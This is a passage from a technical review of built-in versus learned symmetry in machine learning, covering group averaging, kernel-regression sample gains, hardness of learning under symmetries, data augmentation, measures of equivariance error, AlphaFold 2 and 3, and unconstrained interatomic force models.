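The gain also shrinks as data accumulate. Averaging over orderings removes an excess error of 9 with 12 samples, 1 with 20 and 0.01 with 911. With fewer samples than weights, averaging helps even if the labels have no noise, because the samples don't determine all the weights. Given five noiseless samples, the fit with the smallest weights has an expected error of half the squared length of the true weight vector. Averaging removes about 42% of that error.

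### Kernel regression: more samples or fewer dimensions

Kernel regression can fit both linear and nonlinear functions. It predicts the output for a new input x as a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs, Σ aᵢ K(xᵢ, x), where the kernel K measures similarity. Averaging K over the group makes the predictions invariant, because the similarity of two inputs then depends only on their orbits. *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Invariance in Kernel Methods* (Elesedy, 2021) extends the split into symmetric and anti-symmetric parts to kernel regression. With noisy labels, the gain from averaging is strictly positive if the kernel can express any anti-symmetric functions.

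How fast the error falls is the subject of Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*. They assume a target with s derivatives and inputs from a bounded curved space. With an invariant kernel, the excess error is then at most a constant times

(σ²V/n)^(s/(s + d/2)),

where V is the volume and d the dimension of the space of orbits. They also prove that no method whatsoever can beat this rate on all such targets, except by a constant factor. The gain is therefore not a by-product of a loose bound.

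A finite group with |G| transformations divides V by |G|, which has the same effect as multiplying the number of examples, n, by |G|. The factor is 4 for quarter-turns, 1,024 for shifts of a 32 by 32 image that wrap around at the edges, and 3,628,800 for reorderings of ten items.

That last number seems to conflict with the tenfold saving in linear regression. The way Tahmasebi and Jegelka's proof counts functions explains the difference. Functions on a circle can be built from a constant plus one sine and one cosine wave at each frequency, which gives 2K + 1 building blocks up to frequency K. A reflection of the circle leaves K + 1 of them unchanged, which is two out of three for K = 1 but 101 out of 201 for K = 100. The invariant share approaches 1/|G| only when the functions contain fine detail, and a learner needs many samples to fit fine detail. Linear functions of ten inputs have no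 such detail, and their invariant share is one in ten.

A continuous group can also lower the dimension d, which raises the exponent. For example, the positions of two atoms around a fixed central atom take six numbers to describe, but only three if rotations are ignored: the two distances from the centre and the angle between the two directions. For smoothness s = 4, the exponent rises from 4/(4 + 3) = 0.57 to 4/(4 + 1.5) = 0.73. Cutting the error to a tenth then takes about 24 times as much data instead of 56 times as much.

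With s = 4 and d = 6, quarter-turn symmetry divides the error bound by 4^0.57, or about 2.2, at every sample size. The advantage from a lower dimension instead grows with the sample size n.

### How far the kernel results apply to networks

A theorem shows that as a network's layers become infinitely wide, training it becomes equivalent to regression with a fixed kernel. This kernel, known as the neural tangent kernel, depends only on the architecture. Tahmasebi and Jegelka cite this equivalence as a reason to think their results are relevant to networks. Elesedy believes that the kernel results can be extended to wide invariant networks, but does not prove it. Networks of practical width also change their internal representations during training, which a fixed kernel cannot do, so for them the factor |G| is a prediction to test.

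Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, tested the theoretical data saving from symmetry on small networks with 1,185 weights. The inputs were points in a ring divided into n identical "petals" labelled 1 and n gaps labelled 0, so n rotations left the labels unchanged. The symmetric network averaged its output over the n rotated copies of a point. For values of n from 1 to 12, Adly recorded how many training points each network needed to reach 80% accuracy in at least three of five runs. More petals make the task harder for every network, so the useful measure is the number of points the unconstrained network needs divided by the number the symmetric one needs. If the theory carries over to these networks, this ratio should grow in proportion to n, with a slope of 1 on a log-log plot.

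The estimated slope was 1.28, but the more cautious of two confidence intervals ran from −0.63 to 1.72, and a repeat with more closely spaced sample sizes gave −0.82. In another repeat, the estimate fell from 0.96 at a target accuracy of 70% to 0.14 at 85%. Adly, who chose this measure after seeing the first results, calls the study exploratory. The study does not settle whether the factor |G| holds for such networks.

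In a control experiment, Adly built a network that averaged over the same number of rotated copies as the symmetric network, but with each rotation only 0.7 times the correct angle. It needed more data than the unconstrained network, so the symmetric network's benefit cannot come just from averaging or from having some constraint of that strength.

The factor |G| also does not depend on which inputs occur. Zhu, An and Huang (2021), in *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Model Invariance from a Data Perspective*, define N as the smallest number of training examples from which the transformations can generate all n examples in the training set. The complexity of an invariant model is at most proportional to √(N/n). If the training set contained 1,000 pictures in four orientations each, N/n would be 1/4. But no two CIFAR-10 photographs are rotated copies of each other, so for rotations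 N = n and the bound shows no benefit from invariance.

Zhu and colleagues get a more useful result by assuming that the model's output changes only gradually with its input, which lets them include approximate copies in the count. They estimated this looser count for common transformations on four image collections. Transformations with a smaller count, such as changes of viewpoint for three-dimensional objects and cropping for photographs, tended to give a smaller gap between training and test error. They caution that enforcing invariance can also raise the training error, in which case a smaller gap need not mean a lower test error.

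### When the target lacks the symmetry

If a network has a built-in symmetry that the target lacks, some error is unavoidable. Suppose a 6 turned by 180 degrees is exactly a 9, and each digit makes up a tenth of the data. We can pair every 6 with the 9 it turns into. A classifier that is invariant under half-turns gives both members of a pair the same label, so it gets at least one of them wrong. The pairs make up a fifth of the data, so the classifier errs on at least 10% of all digits.

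*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule for classification. The best invariant classifier gives every orbit its most common label, so the lowest possible error is the total probability of the inputs whose label differs from the majority of their orbit. If 6s made up 15% of the data and 9s only 5%, the best invariant classifier would label both as 6, and the lowest possible error would be 5%.

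Wang and colleagues compared an ordinary convolutional network with one that was invariant under quarter-turns and mirror flips. On printed digits, the invariant network scored 92.5% and the ordinary one 96.6%. Almost all of the loss was on 6s and 9s. The invariant network recognised 63% of the 6s and 76% of the 9s, against about 95% and 96% for the ordinary network. Its error of 7.5% is below the 10% minimum expected if a turned 9 were identical to a 6, which they attribute to fonts in which the two differ slightly. On handwritten digits, the invariant network scored 96.2% and the ordinary one 98.2%. The invariant network's largest loss there was on the 2, which looks like a 5 when flipped.

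For numerical targets, the floor follows from the same split as before, now applied to the target. Write f* = f̄* + f*⊥ and let h be any invariant predictor. Since f̄* − h is invariant, the cross term vanishes again:

E[(f* − h)²] = E[(f̄* − h)²] + E[(f*⊥)²] ≥ E[(f*⊥)²].

The unavoidable error is the average squared size of the target's anti-symmetric part, and the best invariant predictor, f̄*, reaches it. If the target is x² + 0.5x and the predictor must treat x and −x alike, the unavoidable error is 0.25 for inputs that are symmetric around zero with variance 1. Wang and colleagues prove a version that doesn't require symmetric inputs. In that version, the unavoidable error is the variance of the target within each orbit, weighted by how often each input occurs and averaged over orbits.

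They found a similar ceiling in a simulated robot task. In some trials the robot stacked a triangle on a cube, so mirroring the scene should mirror the action. In others it pushed a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right, so mirroring the scene should not mirror the action. A policy with mirror symmetry built in cannot tell left from right, so it can succeed in at most half of the pushing tasks. Its success rate closely followed the predicted maximum as the mix of tasks changed.

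A slightly wrong symmetry can still help when data are scarce. Suppose the true weights in the ten-weight regression are not quite equal, and their squared deviations from their mean sum to b². Averaging the fitted weights still removes the 9/(n − 11) of error that comes from noise, but it adds b². It therefore helps with n = 20 samples if b² is less than 1, but with n = 911 only if b² is less than 0.01. Because a fixed constraint that helps on a small dataset can be harmful on a large one, there is reason to let training determine the constraint's strength, as relaxed equivariance does.

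### When the data have a preferred orientation

The proof that averaging cannot hurt also assumes that all members of an orbit are equally likely. Elesedy and Zaidi call this a natural assumption in areas such as medical imaging. The assumption is false for most photographs, because people and furniture usually appear upright.

Averaging can increase the error when the inputs are not distributed symmetrically. Suppose the target is x², which is the same for x and −x, but every input is x = 1. The function f(x) = x² + 0.5(x − 1) equals 1 at x = 1, which is exactly right, and 0 at x = −1. Averaging the two values gives 0.5, so the squared error rises from 0 to 0.25. The training data did not include x = −1, so the function's value there was arbitrary, and averaging mixed it into the prediction at x = 1.

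Building the symmetry in before training avoids this problem, because training then fits the averaged function itself. But a network with built-in symmetry can't use orientation as a clue. Wang and colleagues call a symmetry extrinsic when its transformations turn inputs that occur into inputs that never occur. In their example of the danger, the points (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, 1) belong to one class and (1, −1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1) to the other. The third coordinate alone separates the classes. A linear classifier that must ignore the sign of that coordinate has to rely on the first two, where each class occupies two opposite corners of a square. No straight line separates the classes there, so the classifier gets at most three of the four points right.

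This harm differs from the one in the example of the 6 and the 9. Only one point in each orbit occurs in the data, so the error floor is zero. A flexible enough invariant network could label all four points correctly, but it would have to learn a harder function. Wang and colleagues tested the effect with neural networks on two interleaved spirals at different heights. An unconstrained network could separate the spirals by height alone, while a network that ignored the sign of the height had to learn the boundary between them. As the share of such data grew, the invariant network became less accurate and the unconstrained one more accurate.

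Other results show the opposite. Cohen and Welling's quarter-turn layers helped on CIFAR-10, whose photographs are mostly upright, and Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which an extrinsic symmetry improved performance. But on objects that always stood in the same pose, the partly relaxed network described above did far better than the strictly equivariant one. No general theorem here determines which effect will be larger.

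Whether a built-in symmetry helps also depends on where the network will be used. Wang and colleagues assume that training and test inputs come from the same distribution. If objects appear in new poses only after training, the symmetry may help even though it did not help on the original data.

### When gradient descent cannot find the function

The gains described so far reduce the number of examples needed to determine the right function. Finding that function can still take an impractical amount of computation, even when the data are sufficient. *On the hardness of learning under symmetries* (Kiani, Le and colleagues, 2024) proves that in several settings a known symmetry does not make the search easy.

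A learner that uses correlational statistical queries never sees individual examples. It chooses a function q(x) and receives the average of q(x)·y over the data, where y is the label, with an error of up to some tolerance τ. It can repeat this with as many functions as it likes. Gradient descent on squared error is a special case, because the gradient for each weight has one term that doesn't involve the labels and another that is the average of y times the derivative of the network's output, which is such a query. Estimating an answer to within τ takes on the order of 1/τ² samples, so a learner that needs extremely precise answers needs an extremely large number of samples.

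A simple case shows why symmetry may not be enough. Suppose the input is a string of n bits and the target can be any yes-or-no function that is invariant under a group G. Kiani and colleagues prove that a learner needs at least about τ²2^(n−1)/|G| queries, where τ is the tolerance, even with a broader type of query. With 50 bits and a tolerance of 0.01, this is 56 billion queries without symmetry. Invariance under all 50 cyclic shifts reduces it to 1.1 billion, but each additional bit still nearly doubles the number. Symmetry lowers the bound by a factor of |G|, which is too little when the number of possible functions grows so much faster. Full permutation symmetry is an exception, because only the number of ones in the string then matters, and the bound shrinks to the order of √n.

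The main results concern functions that small symmetric networks can represent. In one family, each function takes a random graph, counts the nodes whose number of connections is in a chosen set, and outputs whether that count is odd. A graph network with one round of message passing and a small network on top can compute every such function. But knowing how well the labels correlate with one of these functions reveals almost nothing about the others, so the number of correlation queries needed to learn them grows exponentially with a power of the number of nodes. Kiani and colleagues prove similar exponential bounds for one-layer convolutional networks and for graph networks as the number of features per node grows. For some kinds of frame averaging, the bound grows faster than any polynomial.

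The results of small experiments were consistent with the theory. A graph network with more than enough weights could not even fit its 225 training graphs, which had 15 nodes each. A convolutional network with 50 inputs fitted its 500 training examples but failed on new ones.

These worst-case results show that gradient descent cannot efficiently learn every function in these classes, but the hard functions are artificial, and the functions that matter in chemistry or image recognition may be much easier. The proofs assume simple random inputs, mostly normally distributed numbers or random graphs, and do not cover continuous groups such as rotations in space. The bounds may not hold for networks with only a few channels, since fast algorithms exist for ordinary networks with a small, fixed number of hidden units. The bounds for correlational queries also do not apply to every algorithm. For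 certain invariant polynomials, Kiani and colleagues describe an efficient method that uses a broader type of query.

A milder version of the problem occurs in practice. In the experiment on randomly rotated objects described above, training with a relaxed constraint found a function that was better than the one found under a strict constraint and almost as equivariant.

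## Symmetry learned from data

An unconstrained network can learn a symmetry from examples. The usual method is data augmentation, which applies a random transformation to each example at each training step and, where necessary, changes the label to match.

### Averaging inside the loss

Group averaging, described above, averages a network's outputs. Data augmentation instead averages its loss, the measure of error that training reduces. For n examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ, it minimises

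(1/n) Σᵢ (1/|G|) Σ_g loss(f(gxᵢ), r(g)yᵢ).

Nobody needs to compute the inner sum. Each step uses one random g per example, and the resulting gradient is correct on average.

For squared error and an invariant target, the inner average splits in the same way as the errors in the previous section:

(1/|G|) Σ_g (f(gx) − y)² = (f̄(x) − y)² + (1/|G|) Σ_g (f(gx) − f̄(x))²,

where f̄ is the group average of f. The last term measures how much the output varies over the orbit of x, so augmentation automatically penalises asymmetry. Take the top-left pixel of the 2 by 2 image, which is 1, 2, 8 and 3 at the four turns, and suppose the right answer is 3. The average squared error is 7.5. Only 0.25 of it comes from the mean being 3.5 instead of 3, and the other 7.25 comes from the variation.

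Augmentation penalises departures from symmetry only at the training examples and their transformed copies. Suppose the transformation replaces x with −x, the target is x², and the only training example is x = 1. Augmentation adds x = −1. The function x² + c(x³ − x) fits both points perfectly for every value of c, but it gives 4 + 6c at 2 and 4 − 6c at −2, so the symmetry can fail there by any amount. Real networks usually do better between training examples, because their outputs tend to change gradually with the input, but the loss does not enforce the symmetry far from the training data.

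How well augmentation works also depends on whether the task is invariant or equivariant. *Equivariance versus Augmentation for Spherical Images* (Gerken, Carlsson and colleagues, 2022) used handwritten digits projected onto a sphere to compare rotation-equivariant networks, trained on unrotated digits, with ordinary convolutional networks, trained on rotated ones. In naming the digit, an invariant task, a large enough ordinary network with enough augmentation matched the equivariant one. In marking the digit's pixels, an equivariant task, the ordinary networks' performance levelled off well below that of the equivariant networks, even with 5.5 million weights compared with the equivariant networks' 204,000 or 820,000. The ordinary networks were also not designed to handle the distortion from flattening a sphere, so their lack of equivariance may not explain the whole gap.

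### How to measure equivariance error

To measure equivariance error, one transforms the input, runs the network, undoes the transformation on the output and checks how much the results vary. With m(x) as the average of r(g)⁻¹f(gx) over the group, the error at x is

A(f, x) = √( average over g of ‖r(g)⁻¹f(gx) − m(x)‖² ).

This is the standard deviation of the outputs after each has been turned back. It is zero for all x exactly when f is equivariant. If the top-left pixel is supposed to be invariant, its equivariance error is √7.25, or about 2.7, while the sum of the pixels has an error of zero. A network that always outputs zero also has an error of zero, so the equivariance error means little without the network's prediction error.

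*The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) measures equivariance locally. It transforms the input, undoes the transformation on the output, and calculates how fast the result changes as the transformation increases from zero. This rate is squared and averaged over images and output values. The measure captures shifts by a fraction of a pixel, for which convolutional networks are not exactly equivariant. When a layer reduces the resolution of a feature map, or a non-linear function creates detail finer than the pixel grid, the fine detail appears as a false coarse pattern that moves by the wrong amount when the image shifts.

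In one study of 410 image classifiers, including convolutional networks, transformers and networks that use neither convolution nor attention, lower equivariance error was strongly correlated with higher test accuracy. Among models of equal accuracy, the convolutional ones were not significantly more equivariant, although their design is meant to provide shift equivariance. Larger models, more data and better training methods reduced the error more than an architectural change made for that purpose. Because the study compared existing models, it does not show that lower equivariance error caused the higher accuracy. The results also date from 2022 and mostly concern very small transformations, although two other measures, with shifts of up to ten pixels, gave similar trends.

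The same study found that the models' learned equivariance was weaker on test photographs than on training photographs, and weaker still on microscope images of tissue and photographs of retinas. These differences were similar for convolutional networks and transformers.

Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, compared the response of each layer in the networks to an image with its response to a slightly rotated, shifted and rescaled copy. Their method finds pairs of spatial patterns, wᵢ in the original response and vᵢ in the response to the copy, whose strengths have the highest possible correlation ρᵢ. The equivariance score is the average of ρᵢ. The invariance score is the average of ρᵢ |cos(wᵢ, vᵢ)|, which is high only if the matching patterns are also the same. Both scores have a maximum of 1, and higher scores mean more symmetry. A high equivariance score shows that a linear map can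 recover one response from the other. This is weaker than equivariance as defined earlier, because the maps for different transformations don't have to combine as the transformations do.

In an 18-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100, the hundred-class version of CIFAR-10, equivariance was about 0.95 in the early layers and fell with depth, while invariance rose. Both patterns appeared within ten passes through the data. Augmentation raised both scores in the deepest layers, equivariance from about 0.45 to 0.62 and invariance from 0.28 to 0.41. Since equivariance also rose, augmentation did more than make the network discard position and angle.

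Lin and colleagues also compared three architectures trained on a large photograph collection:

| Network | Equivariance, early | Equivariance, late | Invariance, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional (ResNet-101) | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Transformer (ViT-B/16) | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.03–0.06 |
| Neither (Mixer-B/16) | 0.36 | about 0.60 | about 0.09 |

The transformer's low scores are compatible with the findings of Gruver and colleagues, who measured how sensitive the final output is to tiny changes. The scores here describe how image patches respond to rotations of up to 15 degrees, and they exclude the separate vector that the transformer uses for its final classification. A network can give a stable answer even if its patches respond in a complicated way.

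### How a network learns to rotate forces

Molecules are a harder test than photographs because a physical prediction must be right in every orientation. In *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) studied PET, a transformer that takes as input the distance and direction from each atom to its neighbours. Because these positions are relative, shifting the whole structure doesn't change PET's predictions, but PET has to learn rotational and mirror symmetry from randomly transformed training structures. They trained it for 2,000 passes through MAD-1.5, a dataset of diverse molecules and materials, to predict energy, the force on each atom, and stress, which describes the internal forces in a material. Forces computed from the slope of the energy would automatically get their symmetry from the energy, so they made the network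 output forces and stress directly.

The median ratio of equivariance error to the model's prediction error was 10% for energy, 31% for forces and 26% for stress. As in the formula for augmentation, the squared prediction error is the squared equivariance error plus the squared error that would remain after averaging the predictions over all orientations. Imperfect symmetry therefore accounted for only about 1%, 10% and 7% of the model's squared error in a typical structure.

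A further measure identifies the kind of asymmetry by splitting the squared magnitude of any output or internal vector into shares that rotate as a scalar, a vector or a tensor of each higher order. It also separates shares that behave differently under reflection. A correct force has only a vector share, and a correct stress has only a scalar share and an order-2 tensor share.

For about the first 20 passes, all the outputs, including the forces, behaved mostly like scalars. Then the vector share of the forces rose abruptly, and the non-scalar part of the energy fell almost to zero. The order-2 part of the stress appeared only around pass 200, after which the shares gradually concentrated on the correct orders. The equivariance error of the scalar part of the stress rose during training because the early predictions were close to zero and therefore trivially symmetric.

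The order in which these parts appear partly reflects the inputs, which are distances (scalars) and directions (vectors). The layer that processes each neighbour separately can produce higher orders from these, but not quantities whose behaviour under reflection requires combining several directions. Attention can, because it combines neighbours. The features that PET passes to its outputs are still mainly of low order, and a final linear layer filters out most of the components that a given prediction should not contain.

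Domina and colleagues tried to improve this filter by refitting only the final layer to minimise the squared prediction error plus γA², where γ weights the symmetry penalty. The gains were modest for most outputs, so ordinary augmentation had already brought this layer close to the best it could do. For the scalar part of the stress, which the network had learned late, refitting halved the equivariance error and raised the prediction error by less than 1%.

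Other quantities were much harder to learn. One test used 1,000 distorted copies of a small molecule, and the target was a quantity that stays the same when the molecule is rotated but changes sign when it is reflected. Computing this quantity requires combining at least three directions. The network made no progress for about 120 training passes, then improved rapidly once its internal features began to include parts that behaved correctly under reflection.

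Another test used the order-8 part of a molecule's electron density as the target. Standard PET did not learn it in 2,000 passes and drifted towards predicting zero, which again lowered its equivariance error. Domina and colleagues then replaced the input distances and directions with spherical harmonics, the functions NequIP uses to describe directions, each multiplied by a power of the distance. Training still failed with orders up to 2, but the prediction error fell steadily with orders up to 4 or 8. This small inductive bias supplied angular detail that training had failed to build from plain directions. It did not enforce equivariance, because the rest of the network remained unconstrained.

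The same analysis of a network that classifies particle tracks found a few track segments whose predicted class changed when the whole event was rotated. These were mainly fine structures, which the network already classified unreliably.

### Unseen classes and unseen angles

So far, the training data have included transformed copies of every kind of input. Suppose instead that they contain one class in every orientation and another in only one. A person might conclude that orientation doesn't matter for either class, but a learner that compares new inputs with stored examples may not generalise to new orientations of the second class.

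The 2 by 2 images again provide an example. Class A has one bright pixel, and the training set includes all four positions. Class B has two bright pixels side by side, but the training set includes only the version with the top row bright. Kernel regression is fitted to −1 for A and +1 for B, with the similarity of two images defined as the square of the number of bright pixels they share. It fits all five training images exactly and is invariant on class A. Yet it gives −2 for each of the other three rotations of B, and so assigns them all to A. From the rotated examples of A, the regression learned to treat a bright pixel in any corner as evidence for A, but it did not learn to ignore orientation in general. If the similarity is first averaged over the four rotations, the regression gives +1 for every version of B.

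A network can do better than a fixed kernel because training changes its representation. If both classes consist of the same edges and corners, layers that learn to handle these parts at every angle on one class can help with the other. But the loss doesn't require the network to share layers between classes in this way. The increase in equivariance error on tissue and retina images suggests that learned symmetry transfers only partly to new content, even for small transformations.

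A related question is whether a network that has seen some angles can handle the rest. For an exactly equivariant network the answer follows in one line. If y is the right output for x and r(g) preserves lengths, then the error at gx is

‖f(gx) − r(g)y‖ = ‖r(g)(f(x) − y)‖ = ‖f(x) − y‖.

The error is the same at every angle, but it need not be small.

In *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, Wang (2026) tested unconstrained networks trained on part of a symmetry group. The paper is a single-author preprint from Stony Brook University, with experiments small enough to run on a laptop. In the main test, a network predicts how a simulated system of points moves after an action. The training data cover half a circle in two dimensions, or rotations of up to 90 degrees in three. Wang measures generalisation by dividing the error at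 the remaining orientations by the error at the covered ones.

The equivariant network had about 3,500 weights and a ratio of 1, which equivariance guarantees. Wang tested unconstrained networks from about 2 to 313 times that size, with up to 16 times as much data and five runs per setting. In two dimensions, their ratio rose from 30 for the smallest network and dataset to 49 for the largest, because the error fell faster at covered angles than elsewhere. In three dimensions, it stayed between 41 and 106. When augmentation covered the whole group, the ratio dropped to 1.06 in two dimensions and 1.46 in three, so lack of coverage caused most of the failure.

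The controls are reasonable for a study of this size, but the simulated systems are built from the same operations as the equivariant network. Wang acknowledges that this makes the equivariant network's accuracy look better than it might on real dynamics. The overlap doesn't affect the ratio of 1, which follows from the equation above. In a separate experiment without augmentation, the unconstrained network had about half the equivariant network's error at the angles both were trained on (0.22 against 0.43, where 1 is the error of predicting no change).

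An unconstrained network can extend some relationships to new angles. In a simulated block-pushing task, one trained on a quarter of the orientations still predicted the pusher's movement well at the others, with an error of 0.09 on the same scale. That movement is nearly a linear function of the action. But the error for the block's orientation rose from 0.77 to 2.33, which is higher than the error from predicting that the block would not move.

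### What approximate symmetry costs

Exact symmetry requires no training if one averages a finished function over the whole group, but the number of copies can be enormous. Tahmasebi and Weber (2025), in *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry*, compare this cost with the cost of approximate symmetry. An averaging scheme gives each transformation g a weight ω(g), with weights that add up to 1, and replaces f(x) by

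Σ_g ω(g) f(g⁻¹x).

The size of the scheme is the number of non-zero weights, which is also the number of times f runs. The weights must be the same for every input, which excludes frames and standard poses. The averaging complexity of a class of functions is the size of the smallest scheme that works for every function in the class. For exact symmetry, a scheme works if the result is always invariant. For approximate symmetry, it works if it reduces the average squared change under a random transformation to at most ε times its original value.

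The theorem holds for finite groups under what Tahmasebi and Weber call mild conditions. Exact symmetry needs a number of copies proportional to |G|, while approximate symmetry needs only a number proportional to log |G|. They assume a finite-dimensional space of functions that the transformations map into itself, a measure on the inputs that the transformations preserve, and that every transformation except the identity changes at least one function in the space. The space must also be rich enough that exact symmetry does require a number of copies proportional to |G|. For example, linear functions of two coordinates meet the other assumptions for the 100 rotations by multiples of 3.6 degrees, but averaging each function over just two copies of the input, the original and one rotated by 180 degrees, gives zero, which is exactly invariant.

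An example with a rich function class shows why the computation is linear in |G|. Suppose an input has |G| different versions and the class contains a function that equals 1 on one version and 0 on the others. After averaging, the value at each version is one of the weights ω(g). Invariance requires these values to be equal, so every weight must be 1/|G| and the scheme cannot leave out any transformation.

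Approximate symmetry needs fewer transformations than exact symmetry because averaging over random ones cancels most of the asymmetry. For a single function, averaging over k random transformations reduces the squared size of its anti-symmetric part to 1/k of the original value on average, however large the group, so 20 transformations leave about 5%. The number needed grows with the logarithm of the group's size when one set of transformations has to work for every function in a class. For the 3,628,800 orderings of ten items, the natural logarithm is about 15, so the number is about 15 times a constant that depends on ε. In an illustration with 100 rotations of the plane, averaging over five random ones gave a nearly symmetric function.

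The theorem concerns averaging a function's outputs, so it does not give the number of augmented examples a network needs in training. It also does not cover continuous groups, for which no finite number of copies gives exact symmetry in general. Wang built averages over 4, 12 and 60 3D rotations into an otherwise unconstrained network. The ratio of error at unseen angles to error at seen angles fell from 466 with 4 rotations to 96 with 12 and 1.16 with 60. With 60 rotations, the network took about 85 times as long to run, and its equivariance error was still about 1% of the size of its output.

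## Built-in or learned symmetry as models grow

Researchers disagree about whether built-in symmetry still helps a large network with plenty of data. Some expect a large unconstrained model to learn the symmetry anyway, and prefer a simple architecture that runs fast and is easy to enlarge. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, connect this view with Richard Sutton's 2019 essay on the "bitter lesson" of AI research, which says that general methods that improve with scale tend to beat systems with built-in human knowledge in the long run. They disagree with this view and argue that built-in symmetry matters even more for larger models.

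The disagreement can be stated precisely in terms of scaling exponents. In many tasks the test loss falls as a power of the training compute C, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, so that L = F/C^γ, where F is a constant for each network and γ is the scaling exponent. If an equivariant network and an unconstrained one have the same exponent, the ratio of their losses is the same at every compute budget. The unconstrained network eventually overtakes the equivariant one if its exponent is larger, but falls further behind in relative terms if its exponent is smaller.

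### What AlphaFold 3 left out

AlphaFold 3 is the best-known success of an unconstrained design. Its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, had rotational symmetry built in. Both systems come from Google DeepMind and predict the three-dimensional structure of proteins, which are folded chains of units called residues.

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) presents AlphaFold 2, which takes as input a protein's sequence of residues and the sequences of related proteins. Its final stage gives each residue i a frame, made up of a rotation matrix Rᵢ and a position tᵢ. All frames start at the same point with the same orientation, and the network moves them into place step by step.

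In each step, the network computes a few points for every residue in that residue's own frame. A point p of residue i lies at Rᵢp + tᵢ in space. The attention from one residue to another depends partly on the squared distances between their points. Rotating the whole protein by Q turns every point but leaves these distances the same, so the attention is invariant. The network then computes a small rotation and shift for each residue in that residue's frame. The new frames therefore also turn by Q, which makes the step equivariant.

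In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted the positions of protein backbones with a median error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms. Jumper and colleagues write that physical and geometric inductive biases let the network learn far more efficiently from the limited number of known structures.

In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) replaced the final stage of AlphaFold 2 with a diffusion model that has no residue frames or equivariant layers. The model is trained to recover true atom positions from positions with random noise added. To predict a structure, it starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. Training also uses random rotations and shifts as data augmentation.

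They give three reasons for the change. Removing most of the complexity of AlphaFold 2's final stage had reduced accuracy only modestly. AlphaFold 3 also had to handle DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules, which are awkward to describe with frames designed around amino acids. They also found that the architecture did not need invariance or equivariance to rotations and shifts, so they left both out to simplify it.

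AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 trained on protein complexes, on both single proteins and complexes. This comparison does not isolate the effect of removing equivariance, because Abramson and colleagues also replaced the main block of the network, simplified the processing of related sequences and switched to diffusion training. They also added structures predicted by AlphaFold-Multimer to the training data, so AlphaFold 3 learned partly from the output of a network with built-in symmetry. AlphaFold 3 shows that a leading protein model can work well without equivariant layers, but leaves open whether an equivariant version would have been better or taken less compute to train.

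### Generating the shapes of small molecules

A similar result comes from predicting conformers, the low-energy shapes a molecule can take. Wang, Elhag and colleagues (2023), in *Swallowing the Bitter Pill*, trained a diffusion model directly on atom positions. The model's input includes which atoms are bonded to each other, but its architecture, a transformer variant, does not enforce rotational equivariance. It outperformed earlier methods on standard benchmarks, and its lead grew with model size.

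Some of those earlier methods were equivariant. Others predicted only the angles by which parts of a molecule twist around its bonds, and relied on hand-written rules to find which bonds can twist. Errors in these rules limit such a method whether or not it is equivariant, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of equivariance either.

Orientation also matters less in predicting conformers than in many other tasks. The input, a list of atoms and bonds, has no orientation, and a conformer is equally correct whichever way it faces. The same is true when AlphaFold 3 predicts a structure from a sequence. Orientation matters more in predicting forces, because a force that points the wrong way relative to the atoms is wrong.

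### Force models in 2026

Unconstrained networks now compete with equivariant ones on forces too. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) enlarged PET, the transformer whose learned symmetry the previous section described, to 730 million weights and trained it on three large collections of materials. On Matbench Discovery, a benchmark for finding stable materials, PET scored 0.924 out of 1, against 0.925 for the equivariant network eSEN and 0.906 for NequIP. PET had the smallest error on a measure based on crystal vibrations, at 0.119, against 0.125 for NequIP and 0.170 for eSEN. PET's predictions were averaged over a grid of rotations for these scores, but the averaging made a significant difference only to the predicted crystal shapes.

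They also trained a version with 190 million weights on SPICE, a collection of drug-like molecules and protein fragments. Its energy errors were lower than eSEN's on all seven test sets, and its force errors were lower on five. eSEN had lower force errors on water (2.50 against 3.05 milli-electronvolts per ångström) and on amino acids in water (3.68 against 4.37). PET needed three times as many passes through the data as eSEN, but each pass used less compute, and Bigi and colleagues estimate that the total training compute was about the same. These scores are not a final ranking, because there are newer equivariant networks, including EquiformerV3, which *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) cites.

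Even PET has built-in invariance to shifts and to the order of the atoms. To explain why designers drop rotational symmetry instead, Bigi and colleagues estimate how many transformed copies of a structure a network would have to see to learn each symmetry. They assume that energies change noticeably when atoms move by about 0.1 ångströms. Learning to ignore the order of 30 neighbours would take 30! copies, a number with 33 digits. Shifts of a repeating cell 10 ångströms wide would take about a million. For rotations, they count the distinguishable positions of an atom 4 ångströms from the centre, which gives 4π(4/0.1)², or about 20,000. Including turns about the line from the centre to the atom would raise the count to about 5 million. But a large dataset already contains similar groups of atoms in many orientations, and averaging over rotations can remove much of the remaining error.

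A small equivariance error can be useful. In one crystal form of titanium, every atom sits in a symmetric position, so an equivariant model predicts no force on any atom. A search for the lowest energy that starts from this form never leaves it, even though other forms have lower energy. PET's slight asymmetries push the atoms towards a more stable arrangement. But PET can also distort structures that should stay symmetric. In a test on 257,000 materials, 70% kept their original symmetry under a strict tolerance and 88% under a looser one.

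Some unconstrained models do not improve with size alone. In *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025), larger versions of a transformer trained only with data augmentation predicted energies and forces worse than smaller ones.

### Two transformers and colliding objects

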